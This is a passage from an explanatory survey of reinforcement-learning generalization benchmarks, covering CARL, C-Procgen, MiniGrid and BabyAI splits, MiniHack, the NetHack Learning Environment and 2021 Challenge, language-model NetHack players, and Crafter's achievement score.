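In Pendulum with varying rod lengths, seeing the context made no meaningful difference to the average return over 20 training runs. The informed agents did better on some unseen lengths, but the uninformed agent was far better on others. When the agent saw every context feature, some runs never produced a useful policy. Most of those features were constant, so they made the observation larger without adding information about the current rod.

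Benjamins and colleagues report that the context helped in most CARL environments. In one experiment, they trained agents on 16 generated *Super Mario* levels and tested them on another 16. The context was the array of random numbers the generator used to build each level. Agents that received this array did about as well in training as agents that saw only the screen, but they got farther in the test levels. The array may have helped because it contains information about parts of the level that are not yet on the screen.

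Whether researchers should show the agent the context depends on what they want to measure. A test that shows the floor's friction measures whether the agent can use that information, while a test that hides it measures whether the agent can infer the friction or do without it. Benjamins and colleagues note that a robot might have information about its broken leg, only a noisy measurement of the floor's friction, and no information about the mass of an object it must move. A test meant to predict the robot's performance should give the agent the same information, including the noise.

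### Training on a rectangle, bands or lines

Benjamins and colleagues also used CARL to run the tests that Kirk and colleagues had described in terms of friction and gravity. They used CartPole and varied the pole's length and the update interval, which is the time between the agent's decisions. Some agents trained on a full rectangle of values. Others trained on two narrow bands, each varying mainly one feature, or on two lines, each varying only one. The researchers trained each agent for 100,000 steps and repeated every run with 10 training seeds. They drew 1,000 contexts for training and 1,000 for testing.

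Agents trained on the rectangle did fairly well within it and in a fairly large area beyond it. The hardest settings combined long update intervals with extreme pole lengths, much as the cart in the example failed when both parameters rose. But across all the training shapes, neither informed nor uninformed agents reliably handled new combinations of familiar values, let alone values outside the training range.

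The informed agent succeeded at more of the long update intervals, and its advantage was greatest after training on the two lines. Benjamins and colleagues found this counterintuitive because they expected broader training to produce broader generalization. If their description of the experiment is accurate, the result is even harder to interpret, because the informed agent saw the pole's length and gravity but not the update interval.

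When gravity and pole length varied instead, the uninformed agent did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel, so the agent doesn't need the context. This could happen because the gravity term in the pendulum equation depends on $g/l$, which stays the same if both double. But cancellation would explain only why the context was unnecessary, not why it did harm. The harm may have come from how the researchers supplied the context. They suggest that an agent might use a learned summary of the context better than raw numbers added to its observation.

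Tuning the training settings for only one kind of agent could also bias a comparison in that agent's favor. In a separate experiment, the researchers used an automatic search to tune the learning rate and two other settings in three environments. The search found good settings more often and more reliably when the context was hidden from the agent.

### Opening up Procgen

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) rewrites Procgen's code to expose more than 200 parameters across its 16 games. An experimenter can set the number of lanes in Leaper, the player's starting size in BigFish, or how well the character in Ninja can steer in midair. Other parameters change the rewards, the size of the map or how much of it the agent sees. The experimenter can give each parallel copy of a game its own settings and change them between episodes.

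If a game still draws some values at random, C-Procgen can report them, so researchers can group results by those values instead of averaging over seeds. They can also check Procgen's difficulty labels. Tan and colleagues show easy-mode levels that differ greatly in difficulty, including some that look harder than hard-mode levels.

The added control takes little computing time. In a test with 64 parallel games, each step took about 11 percent longer than in the original. Reading the settings took about a fifth as long as an original step, and changing them took about two thirds as long. A program normally does either only once per episode.

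Tan and colleagues report these speed measurements but no learning experiments, so they do not show whether agents learn some contexts much better than others. They do note that longer episodes supply more training data, which is one reason to expect uneven learning. If two kinds of level are equally common but episodes on one last four times as long, that kind provides 80 percent of the agent's experience. An experimenter who sees only seeds could easily overlook this imbalance.

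C-Procgen also lacks a standard test. Tan and colleagues warn that differences in settings can make results hard to compare across studies, and they do not specify which values to train on and which to hold out. Two studies that train on 200 easy levels of the original Procgen run roughly the same experiment, but studies that use C-Procgen must also report their parameter ranges. A method can look better or worse depending on the ranges its developers chose.

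## Purpose-built splits in gridworlds

Suites such as CARL let an experimenter set the physics of a level. In a gridworld, a flat world of square cells, the experimenter can also choose exactly which objects the agent meets in training and save particular combinations for the test. Such a split tests one narrow hypothesis, for example that an agent will understand "red ball" after learning "red" and "ball" in other phrases.

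Gridworlds suit these tests because they leave few other reasons for an agent to fail. The agent usually receives the contents of each cell as symbols, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize a ball from pixels. Training is also fast. Samvelyan and colleagues trained an agent for two million steps in a small MiniHack room in about four and a half minutes. That speed makes it practical to repeat an experiment with a single feature changed.

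### MiniGrid and BabyAI

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built MiniGrid to run BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows written instructions. Its rooms contain balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colors. The agent can turn, step forward, and pick up or drop objects, and a key opens only doors of its own color. At each step, the agent reads its instruction and sees the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it, so it has to turn or walk to see anything else.

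BabyAI's generators produce missions, each consisting of an instruction and a starting layout. The grammar has few parts but allows an enormous number of instructions. An object's description combines an article (two options), a color or none (seven), a type (four) and a relative location such as "behind you" or none (five), which gives 280 descriptions. The agent can go to any of these, pick up the 210 that aren't doors, open the 70 that are, or put one of the 210 next to any of the 280. That makes 59,360 commands. A sentence may join two commands with "and", then join two such groups with "then" or "after", for a total of about

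$$2\,(59{,}360 + 59{,}360^2)^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19}$$

BabyAI has 19 levels, each a distribution of missions that requires certain abilities. Some levels differ in only one respect. For example, two require the agent to reach a red ball, but the distracting objects are grey boxes in the first and balls, boxes and keys of any color in the second. Agents that imitated a scripted expert needed about 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations to solve 99 percent of missions in the first level and 50,000 to 62,000 in the second. Since only the distracting objects differed, the agents needed the extra demonstrations to learn to tell a red ball from, say, a red box or a blue ball.

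For the main results, the researchers trained a separate agent on a million demonstrations from each level and tested it on 512 missions from the same level. In GoToLocal, where the agent must reach a named object in a room with several others, it succeeded on 99.8 percent of missions. This success rate does not measure generalization to new pairs of color and type, because a million demonstrations include every pair thousands of times.

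The success rate on BossLevel, which requires all the abilities at once, was 77 percent. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues later raised it to 90.4 percent with three small changes to the network (*BabyAI 1.1*, 2020). BossLevel's longest sentences almost never repeat, so the agent faces new sentences made from familiar parts. But it can also fail because it gets lost in the maze or doesn't find a key. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the methods of the time generalized poorly on tasks with this kind of structure, although their main evidence is how many demonstrations the agents needed.

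### Holding out three of 18 pairs

A purpose-built split isolates the ability to combine familiar words. For example, six colors and three object types (excluding doors) make 18 pairs, from which an experimenter could hold out the red ball, the green box and the blue key.

| | Ball | Box | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Test | Train | Train |
| Green | Train | Test | Train |
| Blue | Train | Train | Test |
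| Purple | Train | Train | Train |
| Yellow | Train | Train | Train |
| Grey | Train | Train | Train |

Every color still appears in training with at least two types, and every type with five colors. Only six of the 816 ways to choose three held-out pairs would remove a color from training entirely, by holding out all three of its objects.

Each room needs distracting objects so that the agent has to use both the color and the object type in its instruction. For "go to the red ball", the room could contain a red ball, a red key and a yellow ball, and the episode would end when the agent touches any of them. The table gives the success rates of agents that follow different rules.

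| Rule | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any object | 33% | 33% |
| Use only the color, or only the type | 50% | 50% |
| Treat each trained pair as a separate name and guess at new ones | 100% | 33% |
| Treat each trained pair as a separate name and avoid unfamiliar objects | 100% | 0% |
| Treat each trained pair as a separate name and match new phrases to unfamiliar objects | 100% | 100% |
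| Combine color and type | 100% | 100% |

A high score on trained pairs eliminates the rules in the first two rows. The held-out pairs then distinguish between most of the remaining rules, but an agent could still succeed by going to whichever object it has never seen. Adding a green box to the test room leaves the agent with two unfamiliar objects, so that rule succeeds only half the time.

The experimenter must also decide whether red balls may appear in training as distractors. If they do, the agent learns that touching a red ball always ends the episode without a reward, and it may avoid red balls in the test even if it understands the phrase "red ball".

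An agent that passes the improved test can combine these colors and types in phrases it has never practiced. It might still fail with an unfamiliar color or a new verb. Running 1,000 test episodes makes the score more precise but covers only three color-type pairs. An agent that always succeeds with two pairs and always fails with the third scores 67 percent. Training six agents, each with a different three pairs held out, would cover all 18.

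Interpreting a low score on the held-out pairs requires two comparisons. Testing the same agent on trained pairs in new rooms shows whether it can handle new layouts. Training a second agent on all 18 pairs shows whether the held-out pairs are unusually hard. If both agents do well, the first agent probably failed because those pairs were missing from its training.

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, ran a similar test with agents that saw pixels. They split the colors and the shapes into two groups each, and held out every pairing of a second-group color with a second-group shape. Each room had two objects, so guessing gave 50 percent. Five agents trained in a gridworld averaged 91 percent on the held-out pairs, compared with 99 percent in training. Five trained in a three-dimensional room averaged 97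 percent on the held-out pairs, but with so few agents the difference between the two worlds could be chance.

These agents could combine colors and shapes, but other combinations were harder. In a three-dimensional room with two objects, Hill and colleagues taught agents instructions such as "find a not box", which meant finding the other object. Agents trained on "not" with only six objects were right 40 percent of the time with new ones, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to go to the object they were supposed to avoid. With 100 training objects, accuracy rose to 78 percent. An agent may therefore fail on held-out combinations because its training set had too few examples for it to learn the rule.

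### Writing a level in MiniHack

MiniHack allows splits with much richer contents. Its levels can include more than 580 types of monster and 450 items from NetHack, along with the game's rules for how they interact. For example, a boulder pushed into water makes a bridge, and a wand of cold freezes lava. Experimenters write levels in the language NetHack's developers created for writing the game's levels.

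One of Samvelyan and colleagues' sample descriptions defines a game of hide and seek in which the agent must reach a staircase without letting a powerful monster see it. Clouds and trees both block the view, but the agent can pass only through the clouds. The table shows what the description determines and what it leaves to chance.

| Part of the level | Fixed | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | An open rectangle, 11 cells by 9 | Nothing |
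| Clouds and trees | About 33 percent of the floor becomes cloud, then 25 percent of the remaining floor becomes trees | Which cells change |
| Clear paths | Two lines of open floor between opposite corners | The route each line takes |
| Apple | One, near the middle | The exact cell |
| Monster | One, hostile, from six listed classes, in one of three listed corners | The class, the particular monster and the corner |
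| Staircase | In another of the three corners | Which one |

The instructions for clear paths come after those for trees, so the paths cut through any trees in the way and the agent can always reach every corner. If the paths came first, later trees could block them.

An experimenter can turn this description into a split by editing one line. To test whether the agent can hide from an unfamiliar monster, they could remove dragons from the list of monsters for training and list only dragons for the test. The terrain would have the same distribution in both. Some MiniGrid splits don't transfer to MiniHack, though. For example, an experimenter couldn't hold out the blue key, because keys and doors have no color in NetHack.

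### MiniHack's own results

Samvelyan and colleagues trained their main agents on the full distribution of levels, so the scores do not measure a generalization gap. In the KeyRoom tasks, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the staircase behind it. With random positions, all three training methods solved the version with a 5 by 5 outer room, but none solved the 15 by 15 version.

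The agents in the large room never learned to solve their training levels, so they had little to generalize. The paper presents this result as an inability to generalize at scale, but its own list of tasks classifies KeyRoom as a test of exploration. To test generalization across sizes, an experimenter would train agents in the small room and test them in the large one.

Another of their experiments did change the levels between training and testing. They used PAIRED, which trains a level generator alongside two agents, to fill a 5 by 5 room with walls, lava, monsters and locked doors. The protagonist trained only in this small room but improved on a harder task with two connected rooms, random monsters, locked doors and lava in place of walls. Agents that trained directly on the harder task made no progress. Starting small may have let the protagonist find rewards early, but the protagonist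 also used a different learning algorithm and saw only the area around itself, so the training rooms may not explain the whole difference.

### Crossing lava and finding a sword

A small gridworld can have too few distinct levels to provide a large unseen test set. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) trained each of their MiniGrid agents on a single level of SimpleCrossing, a task about finding gaps in walls, and tested it on 1,000 others. Because the task has so few distinct levels, they added random noise to the agent's observations so that the test levels would count as unseen. The noise changes the observations, but the walls may still be in the same places as in training, so a good score could mean that the agent tolerates noise in a maze it already knows.

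RandDistShift avoids this problem by scattering lava at random. Zhao and collaborators developed it from a MiniGrid task to test agents that plan ahead (*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, 2025). The agent must cross from one edge of the grid to a goal at the opposite edge, and stepping in lava ends the episode. A difficulty setting controls the lava, and the generator always leaves a path to the goal, so failures can't come from impossible levels.

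One of Zhao's splits changes the direction of travel but keeps the same objects and rules. The agents train on an unlimited supply of levels with the start and goal at the left and right edges, then are tested on levels with the start and goal at the top and bottom. An agent that has learned to cross from side to side, instead of heading for the goal, will fail. This shortcut resembles running right in CoinRun, but here the designers planned the split to test for it.

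In another split, agents train on 50 levels at difficulty 0.4 and are tested at difficulties 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Some experiments vary the number of training levels from one to unlimited, which helps separate memorization of the training levels from other causes of failure, such as the new difficulty.

The four test difficulties that Zhao treats as outside the training distribution are not equally far from it. If each of 100 cells became lava with a probability equal to the difficulty, training levels would average 40 lava cells, with a standard deviation of about 5. Levels at 0.35 would average 35, which is common in training, while levels at 0.25 and 0.55 would average 25 and 55, which are rare. Requiring a path would change these figures somewhat, but 0.25 and 0.55 would still be the stronger tests.

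SwordShieldMonster adds a sword, a shield and a monster that guards the treasure. The agent must collect both items, in either order, before it reaches the monster, or the episode ends without a reward. It can't drop an item, so once it has the sword, for example, it can never return to a state without it.

This tests whether agents that plan by imagining situations to aim for choose ones they can't reach. On a 12 by 12 grid, there are at most $144 \times 4 = 576$ combinations of position and items held, so a program can list them all and work out which ones the agent can still reach. Researchers can then check whether a failed plan had an unreachable target.

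Zhao reports that planning agents generalized better when they considered only a few objects at a time, and that learning to reject impossible targets improved several kinds of planning agent. The same group designed both the environments and the agents, so the tests focus on the abilities it was trying to improve.

### Whether the results carry over

Success in a gridworld is weak evidence of success in richer environments, because an agent that can follow new instructions in a gridworld may fail to do so with camera images, clutter and imprecise movements. The usual reply is that failure is more informative, since an agent that can identify every object but can't combine two familiar ideas is unlikely to do better with harder images. Zhao's environments follow this reasoning by giving the agent simple observations and a full view of the grid, so that the difficulty lies in deciding what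 to do.

MiniHack partly addresses the worry about success because it lets researchers add complications one at a time. In a task with four connected rooms, Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents made progress on the plain version and on one with monsters, but not on versions with locked doors or lava walls. These agents date from 2021, but the same tests could show which complications a newer agent cannot handle.

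A gridworld's simplicity can itself make generalization harder, which is a more serious problem for the claim about failure. Hill and colleagues trained agents to visit ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then tested whether they could put the other seven there. The agents did almost perfectly in training in both a gridworld and a three-dimensional room. With the seven held-out objects, they succeeded 40 percent of the time in the gridworld and 63 percent in the room, even though the gridworld agents could see everything and only had to walk to the object and then to the bed.

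Much of the difference came from the point of view. The gridworld agents saw all 81 cells from a fixed position above, so the same object could appear anywhere in the image. When the researchers gave them a 5 by 5 view centered on the agent, training accuracy fell from 99 to 93 percent, but accuracy on the held-out objects rose from 40 to 60 percent. A failure in a gridworld can therefore come from how the agent sees the grid, even when every object is easy to recognize. Zhao's agents also view the whole grid from above, which might make generalization harder for them. Repeating a failed test with a view centered on the agent would help show whether the failure came from the view or from an inability to combine ideas.

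## NetHack as a test and the 2021 competition

NetHack, the game that supplies MiniHack's monsters and items, requires many abilities at once, whereas a gridworld split isolates one at a time. A single game can take a person several days. Its developers wrote it for players rather than researchers, so its difficulty does not reflect a theory of what learning agents lack.

### The game

In NetHack, the player guides a hero through a dungeon drawn in text characters. The hero must descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back out, and get through five especially hard final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. If the hero dies, the player starts again at the top of a new dungeon. Samvelyan and colleagues note that people often take years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack Wiki, a detailed guide written by players.

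Much of NetHack's difficulty comes from how its rules interact. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa, who lives on an island and whose gaze kills. Crossing the water can rust the hero's armor and erase scrolls, and a kraken may drown the hero. A can of grease prevents the rust and stops the kraken from getting a grip, but a cursed can greases the hero's hands instead, so the hero drops any weapon. A towel wipes off the grease and also works as a blindfold against Medusa. A mirror reflects her gaze back at her.

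The generator sets the layout of each level and the location of landmarks such as the Oracle. The hero can have any of 13 roles, from the sturdy Valkyrie to the feeble Tourist. The rules stay the same from game to game. Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and the average winning game can last hundreds of thousands.

### The Learning Environment

Küttler and colleagues turned NetHack 3.6.6 into a testbed without changing its rules. The agent receives a grid of 21 by 79 cells, each containing one of 5,991 symbols, along with the hero's health and other statistics, the inventory and the latest message. The first release had 93 actions: 16 for movement and 77 for commands such as eating, kicking and praying. Each action is a keystroke, and its effect depends on the keys pressed before it. To throw a dagger, the agent presses one key to start the throw, one to choose the dagger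 and one for the direction.

Researchers usually reward the agent for increases in the game's score, which counts the depth reached, monsters killed and gold collected, among other things. Küttler and colleagues set a much harder goal, counting the environment as solved only when an agent wins ten games in a row on unseen seeds with randomly chosen heroes. The longest human streak they found was 61 wins, though those players did not necessarily use random heroes.

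Agents usually train under the full-distribution protocol, which allows little generalization gap. NetHack instead tests how well an agent plays when the layout is always new but the monsters, items and rules stay the same.

### The rules of the 2021 Challenge

The largest comparison of NetHack agents took place at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions over 144 days. Entrants could train an agent or write a program by hand. The $20,000 in prizes covered four tracks, including one for agents that made substantial use of a neural network and one for "symbolic" agents that used none.

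The Challenge gave agents the full keyboard and rotated the hero's role, race, alignment and gender, so a program that could play only Valkyries would do poorly. Hambro and colleagues count 113 actions in this version of the task, while *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) counts 121 in its environment.

The organizers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. During development, each submission played 512 games within two hours. The top 15 entrants in each track qualified for the final phase, where each could make up to three submissions. Each of these submissions played 4,096 games over a day. The game ran separately from the entrants' code, so a submission could not alter the dungeon or its own score.

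No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, not far above the NetHack Wiki's 2,000-point cutoff for beginners. It did better with strong characters such as Valkyries. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, and a similar share reached dungeon level 10, though usually not in the same game. Humans averaged 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning games, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median.

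### How large the symbolic lead was

Hambro and colleagues report that the best symbolic program's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. They also report a fivefold lead, but it compares only the highest-scoring game from each track.

*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) also states that symbolic programs won by a factor of five. In its more detailed comparison, the lead is almost threefold in the median and close to fivefold in the mean. The mean gives more weight to AutoAscend's occasional very good games.

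Piterbarg and colleagues put the lead at more than four times in median score. They do not say which neural agent they mean, and their figure does not match the other two reports. They may have left out RAPH, the winner of the neural track, because much of it was written by hand.

RAPH used hand-written rules to explore, eat and manage its inventory. A neural network took over only when a hostile monster came into view, and it trained on such encounters joined end to end. The threefold lead was therefore that of a fully hand-written program over a partly hand-written one. The lead over agents that learned everything must have been larger, because they finished behind RAPH.

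Learned agents improved during the competition. The best neural entry's median score was nearly five times the baseline's in Küttler and colleagues' original study. The second-placed neural team, from Kakao Brain, used separate networks for five of the harder roles and trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors.

### Why hand-written knowledge helped

AutoAscend reads the screen and keeps a record of every level it has visited, including the items, shops, altars and the age of corpses. It uses rules to choose among strategies, which can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the hero is badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight.

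In a fight, the program scores each of 34 options and takes the best. The options are to move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, to wait, or to write "Elbereth", a word that frightens off some monsters. The team based its damage estimates on NetHack's source code and the wiki.

The hero follows three rules for food. It eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none, it eats carried food when hungry. As a last resort, it prays when fainting, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer. The team found that managing food helped most with heroes that were poor fighters.

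A programmer who has read the wiki can write the prayer rule in a line or two, but a learning agent struggles to discover such knowledge. The agent would have to try praying while its hero was faint with hunger, then notice that this kept the hero alive to earn points later. Praying too often can anger the god, who may kill the hero, so the agent would also have to connect a death with a prayer made hundreds of turns earlier.

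Bots with hand-written rules still had serious weaknesses. In about a third of AutoAscend's games, the hero died after fainting from hunger. Hambro and colleagues suspect that starvation across the entries was partly due to keeping weak heroes near the top of the dungeon, because a hero who doesn't explore finds little food.

### Learning from recorded games

Agents that cannot easily discover good strategies might instead copy them from recorded games. *Dungeons and Data* released two large collections of such games. One contains about 1.5 million games that 48,454 people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020. These recordings show the screen but not the players' keystrokes, so an agent must infer the actions before it can imitate them. The other contains 109,545 games played by AutoAscend, including every keystroke and score.

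The collections also allow a comparison between AutoAscend and people, and the result depends heavily on the statistic.

| Player | Games | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,511,228 | 836 | 127,218 |
| AutoAscend | 109,545 | 5,422 | 10,105 |

AutoAscend's median score is more than six times the human median, but its mean score is less than a twelfth of the human mean, because many people died early while a few earned very high scores. Ranked by median score, AutoAscend is in the top 7 percent of players and the top 15 percent of those who had ever progressed beyond a beginner's score.

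Piterbarg and colleagues trained agents to imitate AutoAscend. They modified AutoAscend to record which of its 11 main strategies had chosen each keystroke, then used it to generate HiHack, a dataset of 109,907 new games. Some agents learned to predict both the strategy and the keystroke, while others learned to predict only the keystroke. Each agent trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, with six runs per method, and then played 1,024 unseen games.

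| Agent | Training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Imitation | 403 | 658 |
| LSTM with strategies | Imitation | 614 | 931 |
| Transformer-LSTM | Imitation | 914 | 1,318 |
| Transformer-LSTM with strategies | Imitation | 731 | 1,151 |
| LSTM | Imitation and play | 779 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with strategies | Imitation and play | 972 | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | Hand-written | 4,918 | 8,556 |

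An LSTM is a neural network with a running memory, and a transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. The paper's headline gain of 127 percent is the increase from 403 to 914 for agents that learned only from recordings, and the 25 percent gain is the increase from 779 to 972 for agents that also practiced in the game. The two gains have different starting points, so they can't be added together. The best median was a fifth of AutoAscend's.

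These records apply to agents that learn entirely from data. Piterbarg and colleagues avoided the hand-made aids that RAPH and Kakao Brain used, and they acknowledge that this kept their agents from getting the best neural score overall.

They also tested whether more data or a larger network would close the gap with AutoAscend. As the number of recorded games rose from 10 to 100,000, the mean score leveled off at around 1,000. A transformer-LSTM with 98.9 million parameters did worse than one with 50.8 million, which they attribute to overfitting. An agent that learns by imitation trains on a finite set of recorded games, so it can memorize them, and a generalization gap can return even though the generator can produce unlimited new games.

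The conclusion that scale alone is not enough comes from experiments that used small networks and short training runs by current standards. But Piterbarg and colleagues report that scores had stopped rising by the end of the 48 hours, so training the same networks for longer would probably not have helped. Their experiments leave open what a far larger network could learn from the same games, particularly one that started with some knowledge of NetHack.

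### Language models as players

Large language models already contain some knowledge of NetHack. BALROG, a benchmark that tests them on six kinds of game, includes the full NetHack Learning Environment. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* documentation, software turns the screen into text, and the model answers with commands such as "north". The standard agent receives its last 16 observations and has no other tools.

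BALROG uses a measure called progression instead of the game's score. According to the research organization Epoch AI, progression depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reaches. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an estimate of how often human players who got that far went on to win, so a progression of 20 percent means that about one in five human games that reached that point ended in victory.

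Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 language models on NetHack without training them on the game. Using ordinary NetHack commands, the models averaged 0.69 percent progression. The researchers then let them choose from 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting nearby monsters. Average progression rose to 1.98 percent, and the cost per game fell from $4.35 to $0.59 because the models made fewer decisions. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of games with the skills and 3 percent without them.

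The skills handle the same routine work as AutoAscend's strategies, but a language model can sometimes deal with situations that no skill covers. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault with a guard who wanted it to leave its gold behind. After several failed attempts, it dropped the gold with ordinary commands and followed the exit corridor. AutoAscend can also escape from a vault, but only because its programmers anticipated the situation.

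Newer models get farther. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra played the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, with a progression of 20.61 percent. They gave GPT-5.6 a coding environment and a complete log of its observations and actions, which it could search with programs it wrote. GPT-5.6's best first game reached 25.66 percent.

They also had each agent play five games in a row on the same seed, and the agent with the log kept it from game to game. The best game in any series reached 40.8 percent. Averaged over ten series, the best of the five games reached 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. Both agents had five attempts, so extra chances alone don't explain the difference. But every game in a series begins in the same dungeon, so the log may help the agent remember where things are as well as what it did wrong. Changing the seed between games would show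 how much of the improvement carries over to a new dungeon. For now, only the first games are comparable to the Challenge, which requires the agent to play in a new dungeon.

Best scores also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's record is the best of five games. Another program, Glyphbox, reached 12.56 percent with GPT-5.2 in the best of 37. If one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scores more than 30,000, the chance of at least one such score is 23 percent in five games and 85 percent in 37.

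NetHack remains unsolved. Cupiał and colleagues write that their results do not come close to solving it, and Fox and colleagues' record of 40.8 percent is not a win. Their limit of 20,000 actions per game also makes winning harder, since even AutoAscend's median game lasts about 28,000.

### Whether score measures progress

Küttler and colleagues recommended the in-game score as a stopgap because they expected agents to remain unable to win for the foreseeable future. The score can distinguish between agents that never win, and a hero who goes deeper and kills more monsters usually earns more points. But the researchers also noted that experts can win while keeping their scores as low as possible.

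The Challenge showed how far score and progress can diverge. According to Hambro and colleagues, a player can win NetHack with a score as low as 12,200. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than twice that without coming close to finishing the game.

Ranking by median score also affected how teams designed their agents. Once a game's score has passed the median, more points don't improve the ranking, so some teams ended such games early to save time for other games. NetHack recorded 46 percent of RAPH's games as ending when the player quit. Some agents, including RAPH, also kept heroes on the first dungeon level, away from dangerous monsters. This can raise a weak hero's score, but a hero must go deeper into the dungeon to win.

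The same problem appears in later results. The table compares mean scores with the average dungeon level reached. The first four rows come from Piterbarg and colleagues, who measured depth only for the best run of each neural method. The last row comes from Cupiał and colleagues, who trained a small language model on recorded games and then on the game itself. Their model could use hand-written skills throughout.

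| Agent | Mean score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, imitation | 658 | 1.11 |
| LSTM with strategies, imitation and play | 1,551 | 1.09 |
| Transformer-LSTM, imitation | 1,318 | 1.36 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 3.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B with skills | 1,016 | 5.86 |

The second agent scored more than twice as much as the first but got no deeper into the dungeon. The language model went nearly twice as deep as AutoAscend but earned about an eighth of its score. The exact ratio means little because the two studies used different game settings, but the choice of measure clearly affects which agent appears better.

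BALROG's progression avoids some of these problems by ignoring gold and individual kills, but its estimates come from human games. A person who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually collected equipment and learned how to survive there, while an agent that runs straight down the stairs can arrive with a weak character and almost no chance of winning. Nobody can check how well the estimates fit AI agents until some agents win the game.

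Hambro and colleagues suggest rewarding a series of achievements on the way to victory instead. This would make it harder to earn credit by staying near the entrance, if the achievements required the hero to advance.

### When the player has read the guide

A new seed gives every agent a dungeon it hasn't seen, but some agents are already familiar with the rules. Players have published a large wiki and many collections of advice, and the game's source code is public. Fox and colleagues think language models have probably already learned NetHack's conventions. A model may have learned that attacking a floating eye is dangerous before it encounters one, while an agent that learns only from play has to find out by losing a hero.

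This changes what a good score would show. It would be evidence that an agent trained from scratch can learn the rules and apply them in new dungeons, but a language model could score well by applying published advice to a new dungeon. That is also hard, because the advice is general and human players with the wiki open still take years to win. The models that Cupiał and colleagues tested scored low, which suggests that knowing about the game is very different from playing it well.

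The benchmark's rules allow reading the guides. AutoAscend's programmers drew on them, and Hambro and colleagues want future competitions to encourage the use of the wiki and even the source code. But a comparison between AutoAscend, a language model and an agent trained from scratch measures how much each one knew about the game at the start as well as how well it plays.

Changing the rules could separate the two. An experimenter could give familiar monsters new powers or swap the effects of common items, then compare a model's results in the altered and original games. Some of the published advice would now be wrong, so the model would have to notice and adapt. The altered game would need to be about as hard as the original, which the experimenter could check by training agents from scratch on both versions. If a model relied on the guides, its performance should fall more in the altered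 game than that of those agents.

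## Crafter and Craftax and the counting of achievements

The organizers of the NetHack Challenge suggested rewarding agents for achievements on the way to victory. Hafner had already built Crafter, a survival game inspired by *Minecraft*, around that idea. Its score depends on how often an agent completes each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie or finding a diamond.

### Eight steps to a diamond

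Each Crafter world has 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees an image of the 9 by 7 cells around the player, with the player's health, supplies and tools shown below, and chooses from 17 actions. The player needs food, water and sleep, and loses health when any of them runs out or when a monster attacks. An episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

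The agent can drink water or pick up a sapling right away, but many achievements depend on earlier ones. To reach a diamond, it must first collect wood, place a table and make a wood pickaxe beside the table. The wood pickaxe lets it collect stone for a stone pickaxe, which lets it collect iron. Mining the diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent makes from wood, coal and iron while standing near both a table and a furnace. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts eight levels of dependency, with the diamond at the deepest.

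The agent starts every episode with no tools, so it has to repeat the whole chain. It can't collect iron or a diamond without first making a stone pickaxe, so no step in the chain can have a higher success rate than the step before it.

The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered.

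### How the score weighs rare successes

Each agent gets one million steps of training. For each achievement, Hafner records the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. If $s_i$ is that percentage for achievement $i$, the score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1 + s_i)\right) - 1$$

This score is the geometric mean of the percentages, with 1 added to each beforehand and subtracted from the result. Without the added 1, one achievement that never occurred would make the score zero.

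Suppose one agent always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never unlocks the other 11. Its score is $\sqrt{101 \times 1} - 1$, or about 9. A second agent unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes and scores $51 - 1 = 50$. Both average 11 achievements per episode, so they earn about the same reward, but the second agent scores much higher because it unlocks a wider range of achievements.

The score also gives extra weight to first successes. Raising an achievement's success rate from 0 to 1 percent doubles $1 + s_i$, which increases the score by the same amount as raising another's from 49.5 to 100 percent. Hafner wanted this weighting because going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1 percent of episodes is a meaningful advance, while going from collecting wood in 90 percent of episodes to 95 percent is not.

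The strength of the preference depends on writing the rates as percentages. If the same formula used fractions from 0 to 1, the two agents would score 0.41 and 0.50, a much smaller difference.

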